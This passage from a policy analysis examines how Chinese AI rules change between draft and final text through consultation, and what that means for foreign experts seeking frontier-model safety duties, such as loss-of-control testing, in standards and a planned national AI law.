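Technical standards often follow a rule, which creates another early period for input. TC260's planned standards on agents are one such opportunity, since someone must decide how to measure whether an agent stays within its limits. Foreign researchers who have built tests for this could publish them in Chinese or work on them with Chinese members of the committee. Concordia AI, which has joined TC260's AI safety working group, could do some of this work.

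### A draft is not a settled Chinese position

Three of the five sets of AI rules changed substantially between draft and final text. A diplomat who cited the April 2023 draft as proof that China would make companies guarantee true answers would have been wrong within three months. Criticism of the draft rules on AI companions for letting minors have virtual partners with a guardian's consent would also have become outdated, because the final text banned virtual partners for minors.

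Not everything in a draft is negotiable. The political limits on content survived in every case, and so did the ethics measures' list of projects that need outside experts. Clauses are most likely to change if they impose heavy costs on many companies or interfere with another agency's work. A foreign government should therefore ask its Chinese counterparts which clauses they expect to keep, and avoid basing an agreement on a clause that industry opposes.

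The same caution applies to texts less formal than a draft rule. Neither the Framework nor the *Qiushi* essay commits the government to a particular duty, and a scholar's model law is not binding on anyone.

### Could consultation weaken safety duties?

Consultation has mostly made the AI rules cheaper to comply with, and it has removed some duties that protected people. Companion services no longer need to have a human take over when a user talks about suicide, and the ethics measures no longer require developers to trace a fault to one stage of the system. A duty to test frontier models for dangerous abilities could be removed in the same way. A few large laboratories that can speak to officials directly would bear its costs, while the benefits would be spread across everyone, including people abroad who have no say.

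Officials also tightened duties during consultation, especially those protecting children, and the CAC brought back traceability in 2025 after cutting it in 2022. Rules for a small group, such as the ban on virtual partners for minors, may be easier to keep strict because they don't affect the rest of the industry. A testing duty limited to the few largest models would have the same advantage.

Political support probably matters as much as cost. In July 2026 Xi said that AI should "always remain under human control". If the leadership comes to treat that phrase as it treats political content, drafters will be reluctant to delete it. Companies might still persuade them to weaken a duty to keep models under control to a duty to take "effective measures", as happened with the accuracy requirement in 2023. TC260 would then write a standard defining what counts as effective.

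Foreign safety experts could therefore be useful during a comment period even if they are unlikely to succeed. Companies have every reason to explain which tests are too expensive, so regulators also need someone to explain which tests are feasible. A public submission in Chinese would at least give domestic supporters of the duty something to cite.

### Rules on chatbots may be a poor guide to frontier models

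All three inferences are based on rules about content, consumers and research ethics. Public comments might matter less for rules on the most dangerous models if the leadership sees them as a matter of national security. Brussee found that CAC rules close to national security barely changed after consultation, and the state security minister is already writing about AI. If the leadership does take that view, official talks might be the only way for foreigners to reach the people who decide.

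Officials may instead have weak views on frontier risks and be unusually open to advice. In Brussee's study, weak views went with larger changes. But a company can persuade an official without firm views as easily as a foreign scientist can, and companies meet officials far more often. Openness would therefore make early advice more valuable, but the effect of that advice would not last any longer.

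Foreign advocacy can also backfire. In a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a safety slowdown and wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world. Four days earlier, three US agencies had accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by training on their output. The Straits Times column *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) reports that China rejected the American warnings as "fearmongering". The *Global Times* attacked Anthropic's call as a "Cold War" tactic.

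Yet the *Global Times* had also reported Anthropic researchers' warnings that AI could destroy humanity within the decade, as a translation in Cowhig's *US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (2026) shows. Chinese state media could accept a foreign account of the danger and still reject the proposal to slow down, since that would leave China behind. Following advice about how to test or contain a model requires smaller changes, and Chinese experts can adopt it without seeming to take America's side.

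Where a proposal comes from also matters, because one from the UN or an international group of scientists would be harder to portray as an American plan. In the translated discussion *Three of China's Leading Scholars Discuss the Future of Global AI Governance*, the scholars support a framework centred on the UN, although they doubt it will achieve much.

### The planned AI law

A national AI law would be the largest test of these inferences. It could create new crimes, bind every ministry and cover models that companies never release. The legislature would also normally publish more than one version and count the comments, giving researchers much more to compare than a CAC rule does.

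Scholars have been writing model laws since 2023. Groups from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and the China University of Political Science and Law each wrote one of about 30 pages. Scholars at Nanjing University published a 13-page "basic law" on 9 April 2026. AI Safety China reports that the Nanjing draft bans uses such as terrorism, large-scale unlawful surveillance and the manipulation of minors, and lists high-risk activities in fields such as health care, justice and critical infrastructure. It also covers systems whose ability to make automated decisions or spread across borders may create systemic risk. In October Caixin, a Chinese business news outlet, reported that Zhejiang University had released its own proposal.

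The choice between a detailed law and a short one matters to foreigners concerned about frontier risks. With a detailed law, the legislature could settle whether developers must test for loss of control. A short law would leave most such questions to departmental rules and standards, and so to the CAC's process, which allows a month for comments and doesn't publish them. Chen Kun, the lead author of the Nanjing draft, had earlier proposed a basic law alongside separate statutes on risk, innovation and the public sector, which would spread the decisions over several texts.

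Officials have promised progress several times in 2026 without publishing a draft.

- **May:** The legislature's plan, published on the same day as the State Council's, asked the responsible bodies to research and draft legislation on the "healthy development" of AI, with deliberation only if circumstances allow, according to Chen Lei's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* ("Give encouraging innovation and supporting development a prominent place"), an interview article in *Legal Daily*.
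- **July:** A spokesman for the planning agency promised to speed up the AI Law, as the technology site IT之家 reported.
- **November:** Wang Ruomeng, an official at the same agency, promised faster work on "basic" and "comprehensive" legislation, along with safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI, according to Caixin.

Two articles in Chinese state media in April argued that conditions were not ripe for the law and that a systematic law would be too rigid for a fast-changing technology. The agency making the promises also signed the two CAC rules with the largest concessions to industry, and the law's working title stresses development. An early draft may therefore contain few costly duties for consultation to remove.

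If influence really is greatest before publication, foreign experts have the best chance to affect the law now, while officials are still deciding which dangers it should cover. The first official draft will show whether the law would require developers to guard against loss of control, or whether that risk still appears only in speeches. If the draft includes a specific duty, such as testing the largest models before release, later versions will show whether officials keep it, weaken it to "effective measures" or remove it after consultation.
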